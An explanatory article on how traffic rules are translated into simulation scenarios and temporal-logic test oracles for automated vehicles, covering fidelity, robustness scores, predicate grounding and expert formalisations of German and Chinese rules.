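# Turning traffic rules and safety requirements into executable tests for autonomous vehicles, and measuring how faithful the translation is

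## What a traffic rule has to become before it can test a vehicle

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that drive a vehicle in place of a person. Its developers and the authorities that license it need to know whether it obeys traffic law. Legislators wrote that law for people, who fill its gaps with common sense. To run thousands of tests by computer, engineers have to turn each rule into a narrower form called a specification, which consists of a driving situation the computer can simulate and a condition it can check as true or false. They do this by hand, and now also use large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, to read rules and draft specifications.

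Much of this testing happens in simulation, because proving safety by mileage alone would take an impractical amount of driving, as Kalra and Paddock showed in 2016. Engineers have since turned increasingly to picking out the situations that matter and putting the vehicle into them on purpose, a change that *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) dates to 2017.

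### A speed limit and a turn signal

An executable test consists of a scenario and a test oracle. The scenario includes the road, the weather, and the other road users and their movements, and it must create the situation in which the rule applies. The test oracle is the condition that decides whether the vehicle passed or failed. Some vehicle regulations prescribe their own tests, but a traffic code does not, and its wording usually specifies each part only partially. Two ordinary rules illustrate this: a driver must not exceed the speed limit, and a driver must signal before changing lane or overtaking.

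The machinery is the same for both. A simulator is a program that models a road, moves virtual traffic along it and feeds the ADS the data it would receive on a real road. The ADS responds with steering, throttle and braking commands, and the simulator moves its car, called the ego vehicle, accordingly. Each run produces a trace, a recorded sequence of states such as positions, speeds and signals, which the oracle checks.

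A statutory speed limit can serve as a test oracle almost as written. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) points out that path-planning software can enforce a rule directly if it can be written as an inequality. A test can check such a rule directly too. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022), a framework for testing an ADS against traffic law, gives a small example with a limit of 80 km/h. The ego vehicle starts from a standstill, and the run fails because the trace shows it travelling at 85 km/h at a single time step, step 39.

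The speed rule doesn't specify a situation in which to test it. It applies on every road that has a limit, so any drive counts as a test, even one along an empty straight road that is unlikely to expose a fault. For a more informative test, an engineer will choose a situation the statute doesn't mention, such as a long descent or a place where the limit drops just past a bend.

The signalling rule applies when a vehicle changes lanes or overtakes, but the tester cannot order either manoeuvre because the ADS decides where the car goes. If the ego vehicle stays in its lane for the whole run, the rule never applies and the run passes without testing anything. The scenario therefore has to give the vehicle a reason to move over. One scenario that Sun and colleagues used puts stationary and slow vehicles in the ego vehicle's path, so that it must overtake to reach its destination.

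The signalling oracle takes more work too. A raw trace holds coordinates and headings, and nothing in it is labelled "lane change". Someone has to define a predicate, which is a named true-or-false statement about one moment of a trace, and then ground it by defining how to compute it from map, sensor or simulator data. LawBreaker offers predicates for changing lane and overtaking, and a turn-signal variable with the values off, left and right. Whoever grounds these has to decide, for example, whether a lane change begins when the car starts to drift sideways or when a tyre touches the marking. They also have to decide how long before the lane change the car must signal, because "before" doesn't specify a duration.

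### From words to numbers

Scenarios also start out as words. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of detail for them. Zhou and colleagues found that these were still the most common categories in the surveys they reviewed. A functional scenario is a description in language that experts can read and discuss. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, optionally with a probability distribution. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, and it is the only kind a simulator can run. The table applies the three levels to the two rules, using illustrative numbers.

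| Level | Speed limit | Signalling before overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The ego vehicle approaches a point where the limit drops. | The ego vehicle comes up behind a slower truck on a two-lane motorway, and the left lane is free. |
| Logical | Old limit 80 km/h, new limit 50 km/h; starting speed 60–80 km/h; distance to the sign 100–400 m | Truck speed 60–80 km/h; starting gap 40–120 m |
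| Concrete | Starting speed 75 km/h; distance 200 m | Truck speed 70 km/h; gap 80 m |

One logical scenario yields many concrete ones. According to *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023), the total depends on the number of variables, the width of their ranges and the step size. If the tester varies the truck's speed in steps of 5 km/h and the gap in steps of 20 m, there are five values of each and 25 concrete scenarios. Running each of these in three kinds of weather brings the total to 75.

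*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) found that practitioners had applied the original definitions of these levels ambiguously. It was unclear, for instance, whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the whole course of events. The paper uses separate terms for the two, because the whole course of events exists only after the run, when the ADS has made its choices. It also describes a later addition, the abstract scenario, which sits between the functional and logical levels. An abstract scenario states formal constraints on what must happen (the ego vehicle is behind the truck, and later it is in front) without fixing the numerical values that would produce it.

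A concrete scenario, however precise, does not specify the behaviour of the ego vehicle, so its outcome is open, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes. To become a test case, it also needs the oracle, which determines whether the vehicle's behaviour passes. Menzel and colleagues take this requirement from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for vehicle electronics, under which every test case must state "the expected behavior including acceptable variations". For a traffic rule, the acceptable variations are whatever the law permits.

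A rule can be untestable because it can't be written as a formula or because the simulator can't reproduce the situation it covers. Sun and colleagues found 60 rules that constrain a vehicle's behaviour in the regulations that implement China's road traffic safety law. They could express 57 of them in their specification language, but could test only 24. A few rules were too vague to express, such as a duty to "obey the instructions" of ferry staff. The others were untestable mostly because the simulator's maps had no railway crossings or traffic lights with arrows. None of the 12 motorway rules was testable, although all 12 had a formula. These results come from one simulator in 2022, and better maps would make more rules testable, but they show that the number of formulas can overstate how many rules can be tested.

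### Why a drive without a collision proves little

The easiest oracle to write uses no traffic law. It checks only whether the ego vehicle reaches its destination without hitting anything. Sun and colleagues call such oracles weak and note that a vehicle could run a red light at every junction and still pass.

Their own tests produced less contrived cases. They ran two versions of Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, against the 24 testable rules and found violations of 14. Both versions broke the articles on left and right turn signals, but none of those runs ended in an accident, so a collision oracle would have passed them all. Neither version exceeded the ordinary speed limits in Article 45, but both broke the rule that requires lower speeds in conditions such as heavy rain and fog. Tests run only in clear weather would have missed that fault.

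The same gap has since appeared on public roads. On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. Both statements can be true, because the department was concerned about the workers and equipment inside the closures, and a collision oracle ignores people the car happened to miss.

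The November events were part of a series. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, again without a collision. The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

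An earlier recall gives some idea of the cause. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in July, describes how seven of the company's cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo blamed the ADS for "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", for failing to recognise the construction zone, or for both. If the first explanation is right, the cars broke the rule because they were avoiding hazards, which is the behaviour that a collision oracle rewards. The second explanation involves a failure that no oracle can catch if the test leaves out recognition. Sun and colleagues, on Baidu's advice, gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects instead of making it detect them, so their results could not have shown such a failure.

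All of Waymo's driverless cars had new software by 29 June, but closed-lane incidents were happening again by October. The July report does not describe Waymo's tests, so it is not evidence that they lacked a check for closed lanes. Such a check can be stated briefly (the ego vehicle never drives in a closed lane), but most of the work is defining "closed", which has to cover cones, signs on a ramp and perhaps a patrol car weaving across the road.

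### Fidelity, and the two ways of losing it

When a test's oracle comes from a rule, the test can be no more accurate than the translation of that rule. Fidelity is the degree to which a specification allows and forbids the same behaviour as the source rule. If *L* is the set of traces that the law permits and *S* is the set that the specification accepts, perfect fidelity means *L* = *S*. A trace in *L* but not in *S* produces a false alarm, because the specification is too strict and rejects lawful behaviour. A trace in *S* but not in *L* is a missed violation, because the specification is too loose and passes a vehicle that broke the rule.

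Small choices in the translation can make a test too strict or too lenient. Sun and colleagues write their speed-limit example as speed < 80. If the law permits driving at exactly 80 km/h, a car that does so fails the test without breaking the law. Similarly, if a rule requires signalling "before changing lane" and the test requires it at least three seconds before, the test will fail a driver who signals two seconds before, which the statute may well allow. A test that only requires the signal to be on at some point during the lane change will pass a car that starts signalling halfway across the line.

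Many rules do not specify *L*. Manas and colleagues mention the duty to keep a "sufficient" distance, which contains no number. China's Article 38 lets vehicles that have already crossed the stop line continue on yellow but does not state how promptly they must do so. To get a definite condition, Sun and colleagues required the car to be moving within two time steps and let the user change that number. Two careful engineers could choose different values without either misreading the law.

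A specification can also be too strict and too loose at once. The same article allows vehicles to pass on green, provided that turning vehicles do not hinder pedestrians or traffic going straight. Sun and colleagues express this in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or within a time limit. Whenever the light is green, the vehicle under test is at the junction, and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, their published formula requires the vehicle to be moving at more than 0.5 km/h within two time steps.

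The formula turns the law's permission to go into a duty to go. Sun and colleagues report one violation of Article 38 in which a car stayed behind a stationary vehicle at a green light. They classify it as inefficiency, and under the article's wording it looks like a false alarm. The formula can also miss offences. It requires nothing when a pedestrian with priority is ahead, so a car that turns across her path on green satisfies it, and the offence goes undetected unless the formula for another article catches it.

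A false alarm takes up an engineer's time, and if nobody questions it, the engineer may "correct" the ADS until it does something the law does not require, such as pulling out around a stopped car at a junction. Rerunning the test does not help much. Sun and colleagues repeated every violation at least three times to weed out those caused by delays between the simulator and the ADS, but a formula that is too strict will produce the same false alarm each time, so someone has to compare the recording of the test with the text of the law.

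Missed violations do not prompt that comparison, because the run looks like any other pass. A tester has to search for them deliberately, for example by feeding the oracle traces that clearly break the law and checking that it rejects them.

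## Writing a rule in temporal logic

Sun and colleagues' green-light formula for Article 38 has roughly the form G(clear_green → F[0,2](speed > 0.5)). Here, clear_green is short for their conditions on the light, the junction and other road users. The arrow means "if … then", G means "always", and F[0,2] means "at some moment within the next two time steps". Almost any rule in temporal logic combines predicates, the connectives of ordinary logic, and operators that specify when the predicates must hold.

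### The operators

The connectives are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). The table lists the temporal operators, with the condition that makes each one true at a moment t. Papers use different letters for these operators, especially for "next".

| Operator | Written | True at moment t if |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G p, □p | p holds at t and at every later moment |
| Eventually | F p, ◇p | p holds at t or at some later moment |
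| Next | X p, ○p, N p | there is a next moment and p holds at it |
| Until | p U q | q holds at t or at some later moment, and p holds from t up to that moment |
| Historically | H p | p holds at t and at every earlier moment |
| Once | O p | p holds at t or at some earlier moment |
| Since | p S q | q holds at t or at some earlier moment, and p holds at every moment after that, up to t |

Suppose a car is moving, stopped, stopped, moving and moving at five successive moments. At the first moment, F stopped, X stopped and moving U stopped are true, and G stopped is false. At the last moment, O stopped is true because the car was stopped at some point, and H stopped is false because it was not stopped throughout.

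The past operators suit rules that allow an act only if something else happened first. At a stop sign, G(enters_junction → O[0,5] stopped) requires a car entering the junction to have stood still at some moment in the last five seconds. If H replaced O, no car could enter the junction without breaking the rule, because the five-second window includes the moment of entry, when the car is moving. H[1,3] stopped would work, because it requires the car to have stood still only from three seconds before entry until one second before.

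Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, write their rules for German dual carriageways in the form G(premise → conclusion), where the premise describes when the rule applies and the conclusion describes the lawful behaviour. An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its premise is false, so a run without a lane change passes every rule about lane changes. This also distorts violation statistics. In the recordings of human drivers that they replayed, violations of the rule "keep a safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lane" made up a tiny share of total driving time but occurred in roughly one lane change in four.

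Some formulas have a different shape. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) formalises traffic disturbances instead of rules, and relies mainly on "eventually" and "until".

"Until" is stricter in temporal logic than in everyday speech. The rule "the car stays stopped until the light is green", written stopped U green, is true only if the light does turn green. If the recording ends on red, a car that waited lawfully throughout fails. The engineer has to allow for that case by writing (stopped U green) ∨ G stopped.

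Definitions also differ on whether p must still hold at the moment q comes true. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, require p only before that moment, as does the driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026). Sun and colleagues also require p at that moment, as does *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). Under this stricter definition, a car that pulls away in the same time step as the light changes breaks the rule. A formula such as (¬green) U green can then never be true, because the light would have to be green and not green at once. An engineer who copies a formula from one tool to another should check which definition each tool uses.

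### Four temporal logics

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the future operators but no clock. It began as a language for specifying concurrent programs, and its standard form applies to traces that never end, as De Giacomo and Vardi recall in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTL is well suited to expressing the order of events. For example, Esterle and colleagues describe passing another car as the ego vehicle being first behind the other car, then to its left, then in front of it.

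LTL cannot express how long any of this takes, as Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. An engineer can work around this by counting time steps with nested "next" operators, but at ten steps a second, "three seconds later" requires thirty operators, and the formula becomes wrong if the recording rate changes.

LTLf is the version of LTL for finite traces, such as test recordings. The syntax is the same, but some formulas have a different meaning. For example, an engineer might write the duty to keep right as G F right_lane, which requires that at every moment the car is in the right-hand lane then or later. On an infinite trace, the car must therefore return whenever it leaves that lane. On a finite trace, it only has to be there at the last moment, as De Giacomo and Vardi show for formulas of this form. A car that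 stays in the left lane until the final step passes if it then moves right, while a car that returned after every earlier overtaking manoeuvre fails if the recording stops during the last one. The conditional version, G(overtakes → F right_lane), still has a useful meaning on finite traces, although it also fails a car whose test ends before it has had time to return.

"Next" also behaves differently at the end of a trace, because X p is false at the last moment whatever p is. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) give the example p ∧ G(p → (X ¬p ∧ X X p)) in *NEUROSTAR*, which presents a system that translates English into LTLf. In LTL, this formula means that p holds at every other step. No finite trace can satisfy it, because each p requires another p two steps later. To be usable on finite traces, the formula needs an exception for the end of the trace.

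Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to the operators, so it can express deadlines and durations. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) prefer it to LTL for traffic rules for this reason. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues use it to formalise the safe-distance rule in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. The ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, but if another vehicle cuts in, the ego vehicle has a limited time to restore the gap, which they set to three seconds. Their premise contains the condition ¬O[0,3](cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in). P means "in the previous state", so the part in brackets is true at the moment a cut-in begins. The duty to keep a safe distance therefore applies only if no cut-in has begun in the last three seconds.

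Maierhofer and colleagues measure intervals in seconds here and in whole time steps in the intersection paper. At ten steps a second, F[0,2] allows two seconds if the interval is in seconds, but only a fifth of a second if it is in time steps.

In that motorway work, software computes every predicate before the MTL formula is evaluated, so the formula receives only true or false. The result is therefore the same for a car 1 km/h over the limit and a car 40 km/h over it. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the numbers. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes STL as an extension of LTL that applies to continuous signals, such as speed, and allows explicit time limits. Its basic predicates compare a signal with a threshold, as in speed ≤ 50. Researchers have also defined numerical scores for MTL, so in practice MTL and STL differ less than one might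 expect from their names.

None of the four logics can express "for every other vehicle", so Maierhofer and colleagues evaluate the safe-distance formula separately for each vehicle in sensor range. The logics also have no geometry, so "left of" and "in front of" enter a formula as bare predicates whose meaning must be defined outside the logic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) observes that earlier work in temporal logic did not formalise the spatial side of traffic rules.

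### Robustness: how far a run is from the limit

Robustness, written ρ, measures how far a trace is from violating a formula, or by how much it violates it. The value is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The definition is recursive, starting with the simplest predicates and building up to the full formula.

- For speed ≤ 50, ρ at each moment is the margin, 50 − speed.
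- For ¬φ, it is −ρ(φ).
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ). For φ ∨ ψ, it is the larger.
- For G φ, it is the smallest value of ρ(φ) from the present moment on. For F φ, it is the largest.
- For φ U ψ, each candidate moment for ψ gets a score, which is the smaller of ρ(ψ) at that moment and the lowest ρ(φ) on the way there. The result is the best of these scores.
- H and O work like G and F, over earlier moments.

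Suppose a car's speed is 46, 49, 52 and 50 km/h at four successive moments. The table gives the margins for a constant limit of 50 km/h and for a limit that drops to 30 km/h at a sign the car reaches at the fourth moment.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 46 | 49 | 52 | 50 |
| Margin, limit always 50 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Margin, limit drops to 30 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −20 |

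With the constant limit, the robustness of G(speed ≤ 50) is the smallest of 4, 1, −2 and 0, which is −2. The car broke the rule, and at its worst moment it was 2 km/h too fast. F(speed ≤ 50) only requires the car to be within the limit at some moment, so its robustness is the largest of the four values, which is 4.

A robustness of exactly 0 can mean either a pass or a fail. At 50 km/h, speed ≤ 50 is true and speed < 50 is false, but both have a robustness of 0. A positive robustness can also mean that the car broke the law. In their example of a car that reaches 85 km/h under a limit of 80, Sun and colleagues report a robustness of 5, not −5, because they score the formula for breaking the law, F(speed > 80). They do this to guide a search for violations, in which the program keeps the runs that came closest to an offence and varies them.

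Robustness depends only on the worst moment. A car that drove at 52 km/h at all four moments would also get −2. Halder and colleagues show the same effect with two paths around a broken-down vehicle. Both paths cross the lane boundary by the same distance, so their robustness for lane-keeping is equal, even though only one returns to the lane. They propose a score that combines the size of a violation with its duration, using an adjustable weight. Averaging across requirements causes a different problem. In their example, one requirement is badly broken, at −100, and another is barely met, at 0.1. Averaging the two gives about −50, which understates the violation by half.

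The definition also combines numbers without regard to their units. One example is the rule "in heavy rain, speed ≤ 30", where rain is a value from 0 to 1 and counts as heavy from 0.5. Since φ → ψ means ¬φ ∨ ψ, its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ). At 50 km/h with rain at 0.1, these are 0.4 and −20, so the robustness is 0.4. The car correctly passes, but 0.4 is a margin of rain, so comparing it with another rule's margin in km/h or metres is meaningless unless both are first put on a common scale.

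### What the formula requires at the sign

If the limit can drop during the run, the formula becomes G(speed ≤ limit), where the limit is a signal instead of a constant. At the fourth moment in the table, the car is still driving at 50 after the limit has dropped, so its margin is −20, which is also the robustness of the whole run.

The formula allows no time for slowing down. If the recording has ten steps a second, a car driving at 50 km/h one step before the 30 km/h sign would have to brake at about 56 m/s² to comply. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a maximum of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle. The car therefore has to brake before it reaches the sign, although the formula has no term for braking. A car that braked as hard as it could just before the sign would also satisfy the formula. Maierhofer and colleagues' rule has a separate part that caps the speed ahead of a lower limit so that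 the car can slow down without braking abruptly. They treat braking as abrupt above 2 m/s², and at that rate slowing from 50 to 30 km/h takes about 31 metres.

A tester who wants to give a car three seconds to slow down after the sign might write G(limit_30 → F[0,3](speed ≤ 30)). This is too loose, because a car could satisfy it by driving at 60 and dipping to 30 once every three seconds. The tester should instead write G(H[0,3] limit_30 → speed ≤ 30), which requires the car to comply at every moment once the limit has been 30 throughout the last three seconds. Both formulas are looser than a law that applies the new limit from the sign itself.

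"At the sign" needs a definition too. Maierhofer and colleagues use the lowest limit among the lane segments the vehicle occupies. The limit of 30 therefore applies as soon as the front bumper enters the new segment. Where the limit rises again, the lower limit applies until the rear bumper has left the segment with that limit.

### Grounding the predicates

This last choice is an example of grounding, the step that connects a predicate to data. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022), which describes a system for monitoring compliance with Chinese traffic law, notes that a program can run an MTL formula only if it can calculate the propositions in it. To make the propositions calculable, the paper breaks 25 articles down into more than 90 detailed clauses.

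Even a simple-looking condition such as "stop line ahead" needs several definitions. In their intersection paper, Maierhofer and colleagues model a stop line as a segment between two points and attach it to a particular piece of lane, so that the software doesn't react to the line in the next lane. Separate functions determine whether the line is in front of the vehicle and how far away it is. Someone still has to decide which point of the car to measure from.

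How a predicate is computed can reverse a test's verdict. For yellow lights, the formula by Sun and colleagues requires a car to come nearly to a halt within three time steps if the stop line is ahead of it and no more than 3.5 units away. Suppose the units are metres, the car is 4.6 metres long and the software measures from its centre. When the centre is two metres short of the line, the front bumper is already 30 centimetres past it. If crossing with the front bumper counts, Article 38 lets the car continue, but the test fails it because the predicate is still true until the centre reaches the line. If the line is missing from the map, the predicate is never true, so the rule never applies and every run passes. A lawyer could approve the formula, which is the same in both cases, and the test would still be wrong.

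The predicate "is overtaking" is harder to define, because the law may not define it. Esterle and colleagues found no explicit definition in the German regulations or the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Earlier researchers had treated overtaking as changing lane, passing a vehicle and returning, while German courts have held that passing is enough. Under the narrower definition, a car that passes and stays in the left lane has not overtaken, so the rules about overtaking don't apply to it. Esterle and colleagues followed the courts by changing the predicates so that the areas that count as "behind", "left" and "in front" partly overlap, unlike in their earlier work. They report that this changes the rule from one about overtaking to one about passing.

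Even "stopped" needs a threshold, because measured speeds are rarely exactly zero. In their motorway rules, Maierhofer and colleagues count a vehicle as standing still below 0.01 m/s (0.036 km/h). Sun and colleagues use 0.5 km/h in their traffic-light formulas, so a car moving at 0.3 km/h counts as stopped only under their definition.

Running the formula on real driving can reveal such errors, even though reading it will not. Esterle and colleagues found mistakes in their predicates by replaying recorded traffic, and suggest that a violation rate close to 100% probably means the formalisation is wrong. This check cannot detect a premise that is never true, because the rule is then never violated.

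### Rules that mark duties but have no clock

Some researchers write traffic rules in Prolog instead, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and "if" rules and answers queries by working through them. A simple ban on crossing a solid line might look like this, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
prohibited(cross(Driver, Line)) :-
    driving_on(Driver, Lane),
    borders(Line, Lane),
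    solid_white(Line).
```

The capitalised words are variables, so the rule covers any driver, lane and line. The four temporal logics cannot do this in a single formula. The first word gives the kind of rule. Deontic logics distinguish three basic kinds: obligation, prohibition and permission. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses all three to encode German court decisions about the solid white line.

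Temporal logic can express obligations and prohibitions as conditions that must or must not hold. Permissions are harder to express because no trace can violate them. De Giacomo and Vardi describe the same problem in planning, where a formula can require that an action happens only when its precondition holds, but cannot express that the action is possible whenever the precondition holds. This is because these logics describe only the run that happened, not the runs that could have happened. For example, G(proceeds → green) requires that vehicles proceed only on green, but no formula in these logics expresses that they may proceed on green. One of the decisions that Zin and colleagues encode allows drivers to cross a solid line if it marks the edge of the carriageway. Temporal logic can express this only as an exception to a rule that forbids crossing.

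Permissions help a vehicle decide what to do next. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) encodes the Highway Code's rules for junctions in Prolog and in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can interpret. The paper translates "can" as "has the permission to", and a vehicle waiting at a stop sign can query the rules to check whether it has permission to enter the junction. Advice that uses "should" or "take extra care" was harder to encode because it describes how a good driver behaves without stating an explicit duty.

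Prolog has no built-in operators for time. When Zin and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 translate rules such as "Stop until the light turns green", it tended to produce a static prohibition that left out the change of light. The omission matters little for that rule if a program repeats the query at every time step, because the prohibition lapses when the light changes. At a stop sign, however, whether a car may enter depends on whether it has already stopped, which can't be determined from the present state alone. The programmer has to add a fact such as has_stopped and write other code to keep it up to date. Maierhofer and colleagues describe this workaround in their intersection paper as hiding temporal information inside the predicates. It turns a question of logic into one of grounding, so a lawyer reading the rule can no longer see how far back the program looks or what it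 counts as a stop.

Zin and colleagues propose adding operators that combine time and duty, or connecting Prolog to an event calculus, a formalism for reasoning about how events change what is true. Until one of these is available, a test oracle for rules about order or deadlines is easier to write in temporal logic. The person writing it can still label each clause of the law as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission before writing any formula. Obligations and prohibitions become conditions to check on every run, and permissions become exceptions that keep those checks from failing a lawful driver.

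## How experts turn statutes into formulas

Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, require drivers to stay far enough behind another vehicle to "pull up safely" if it suddenly slows or stops, but don't specify a distance. Maierhofer and colleagues turned this rule and eight others for German motorways into MTL formulas in four stages, and later used the same stages for intersections.

### From a paragraph to a formula in four stages

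In the first stage, they extract the rule from its legal sources. The safe-distance rule comes from § 4(1) of the StVO and Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their own traffic law. For other rules, they also cite a legal commentary, which explains how to interpret each paragraph. One paragraph can contain several rules. For example, § 4(1) also restricts when a driver may brake, which they formalise separately.

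In the second stage, experts restate the rule in ordinary language, including the situation in which it applies, so that lawyers can check it before it is translated into logic. The restated safe-distance rule is roughly that the ego vehicle must be able to avoid hitting the vehicles ahead in its lane even if they suddenly stop, and must restore the gap within a set time after another vehicle cuts in.

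Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) consulted legal commentary and court decisions for *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* and found that German law sets no fixed following distance. The distance must let the following vehicle stop behind the one in front if that vehicle makes an unexpected emergency stop. The distance needed depends on the road surface, both vehicles' speeds and, with a human driver, response time.

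The third stage defines the predicates. Three of them are geometric: whether two vehicles share a lane, whether one is in front of the other, and whether one is cutting in. The fourth, "keeps a safe distance", contains the physics. It is true if the gap between the vehicles is larger than

d = v²/2b − u²/2c + v·t

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, b is its maximum braking, and t is its reaction time. The speed and maximum braking of the vehicle in front are u and c. The first term is the distance the ego vehicle needs to brake to a standstill. The second is the distance the vehicle in front covers while it brakes, and the third is the distance the ego vehicle covers before it reacts. Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 m/s², c to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 108 km/h (30 m/s), the required gap is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres.

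In the fourth stage, they combine the predicates into a formula that matches the sentence from the second stage:

G(same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬recent_cut_in → keeps_safe_distance)

Here recent_cut_in is short for a cut-in that began within the last three seconds.

The numbers are added after the stage designed for lawyers. The plain-language rule mentions a "predefined time" and a "safe distance", while the three seconds, the reaction time and the braking values are in a separate table of user-defined parameters. A lawyer could approve the rule without learning that it allows a gap of 11 metres at 108 km/h.

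### Who supplies the numbers

Courts sometimes supply a number that the statute leaves out. The StVO lets a driver overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. Esterle and colleagues found a ruling that set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h and, having no figure for cars, used the same one. For other terms, the engineers chose a value themselves or did not say where it came from.

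| Legal idea | What the formula checks | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | At least 10 km/h faster | Court ruling on trucks, extended to cars by Esterle and colleagues |
| Dense traffic | Eight or more road users within 20 m | Chosen by Esterle and colleagues, who found no official value |
| Not speeding up while being overtaken | No acceleration above 0.5 m/s² with a vehicle within 3 m on the left | Chosen by Esterle and colleagues |
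| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less | User-defined parameter in Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Passing a queue on the right at "slightly higher" speed | Less than 20 km/h faster | User-defined parameter in Maierhofer and colleagues |

Experts may also add a number where the law has no vague term. The German stop sign requires drivers to stop and give way. The intersection rules by Maierhofer and colleagues require the car to stand still for three seconds, less than a metre from the stop line. A driver who stops for two seconds, looks both ways and then drives on violates the formula, although the sign sets no minimum time.

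Esterle and colleagues wrote six rules for dual carriageways in LTL: no passing on the right, a safe gap to the rear when changing lane, a speed advantage when overtaking, a safe distance to the front, no acceleration while being overtaken, and the zipper merge. Where a lane ends, the zipper merge requires each driver in the continuing lane to let in one vehicle. Their formula expresses this through the order of the cars. If the ego vehicle follows car A towards the merging point while car B waits in the lane that ends, A must no longer be directly in front of the ego vehicle after the merge, because B should be between them.

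Esterle and colleagues then replayed recordings of human drivers merging in Germany and China, and a program checked the formulas at every time step. About 1% of vehicles in the German recording broke the zipper rule, compared with more than 2% in the Chinese one. Drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. Vehicles violated the speed-advantage formula much more often in China, but this is hard to interpret because the formula encodes German law. The researchers suggest that the regulations, local ideas of what counts as a significant advantage, or the traffic itself could explain the difference.

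Maierhofer and colleagues ran a similar check on more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from recordings of German motorways. They found that 63% kept a safe distance throughout, 78% kept to the speed limits and 37% obeyed every rule tested. Every vehicle obeyed three of the rules: no stopping, no turning or reversing, and forming an emergency lane in congestion. None of those situations came up in the recordings, so the results show that the three formulas don't raise false alarms in flowing traffic, but not whether they would catch a violation.

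Low scores are also ambiguous. If 37% of vehicles fail the safe-distance formula, either many people follow too closely or the formula is stricter than the law. The recordings don't show which, because nobody has labelled them with a court's verdict. Esterle and colleagues wrote that legal experts still needed to verify their analysis.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff argue that nobody can hold a vehicle responsible for a collision if its manufacturer can prove that it always satisfies the traffic rules. To remove at least the mathematical doubt from such a proof, they wrote their rules in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

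The safe distance got the most thorough treatment. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, began with a definition based on the Vienna Convention. A distance is safe if the ego vehicle never touches the vehicle in front when that vehicle brakes as hard as it can and the ego vehicle immediately does the same. To calculate this distance, they compared where the two vehicles would stop. A collision is impossible if the ego vehicle stops before the point where the other vehicle started braking, and certain if it would need to go at least as far as the other vehicle's final position.

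The case in between is easy to get wrong. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the vehicle in front is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². The gap has to exceed 12.5 metres. Comparing their stopping distances, 56.25 and 50 metres, would wrongly suggest that 7 metres is enough. Even with a gap of 10 metres, the ego vehicle hits the other one after about 1.4 seconds, while both are still moving. Isabelle would reject a proof that overlooked this case. The simpler formula that Maierhofer and colleagues use avoids the problem by assuming that the vehicle in front can always brake harder.

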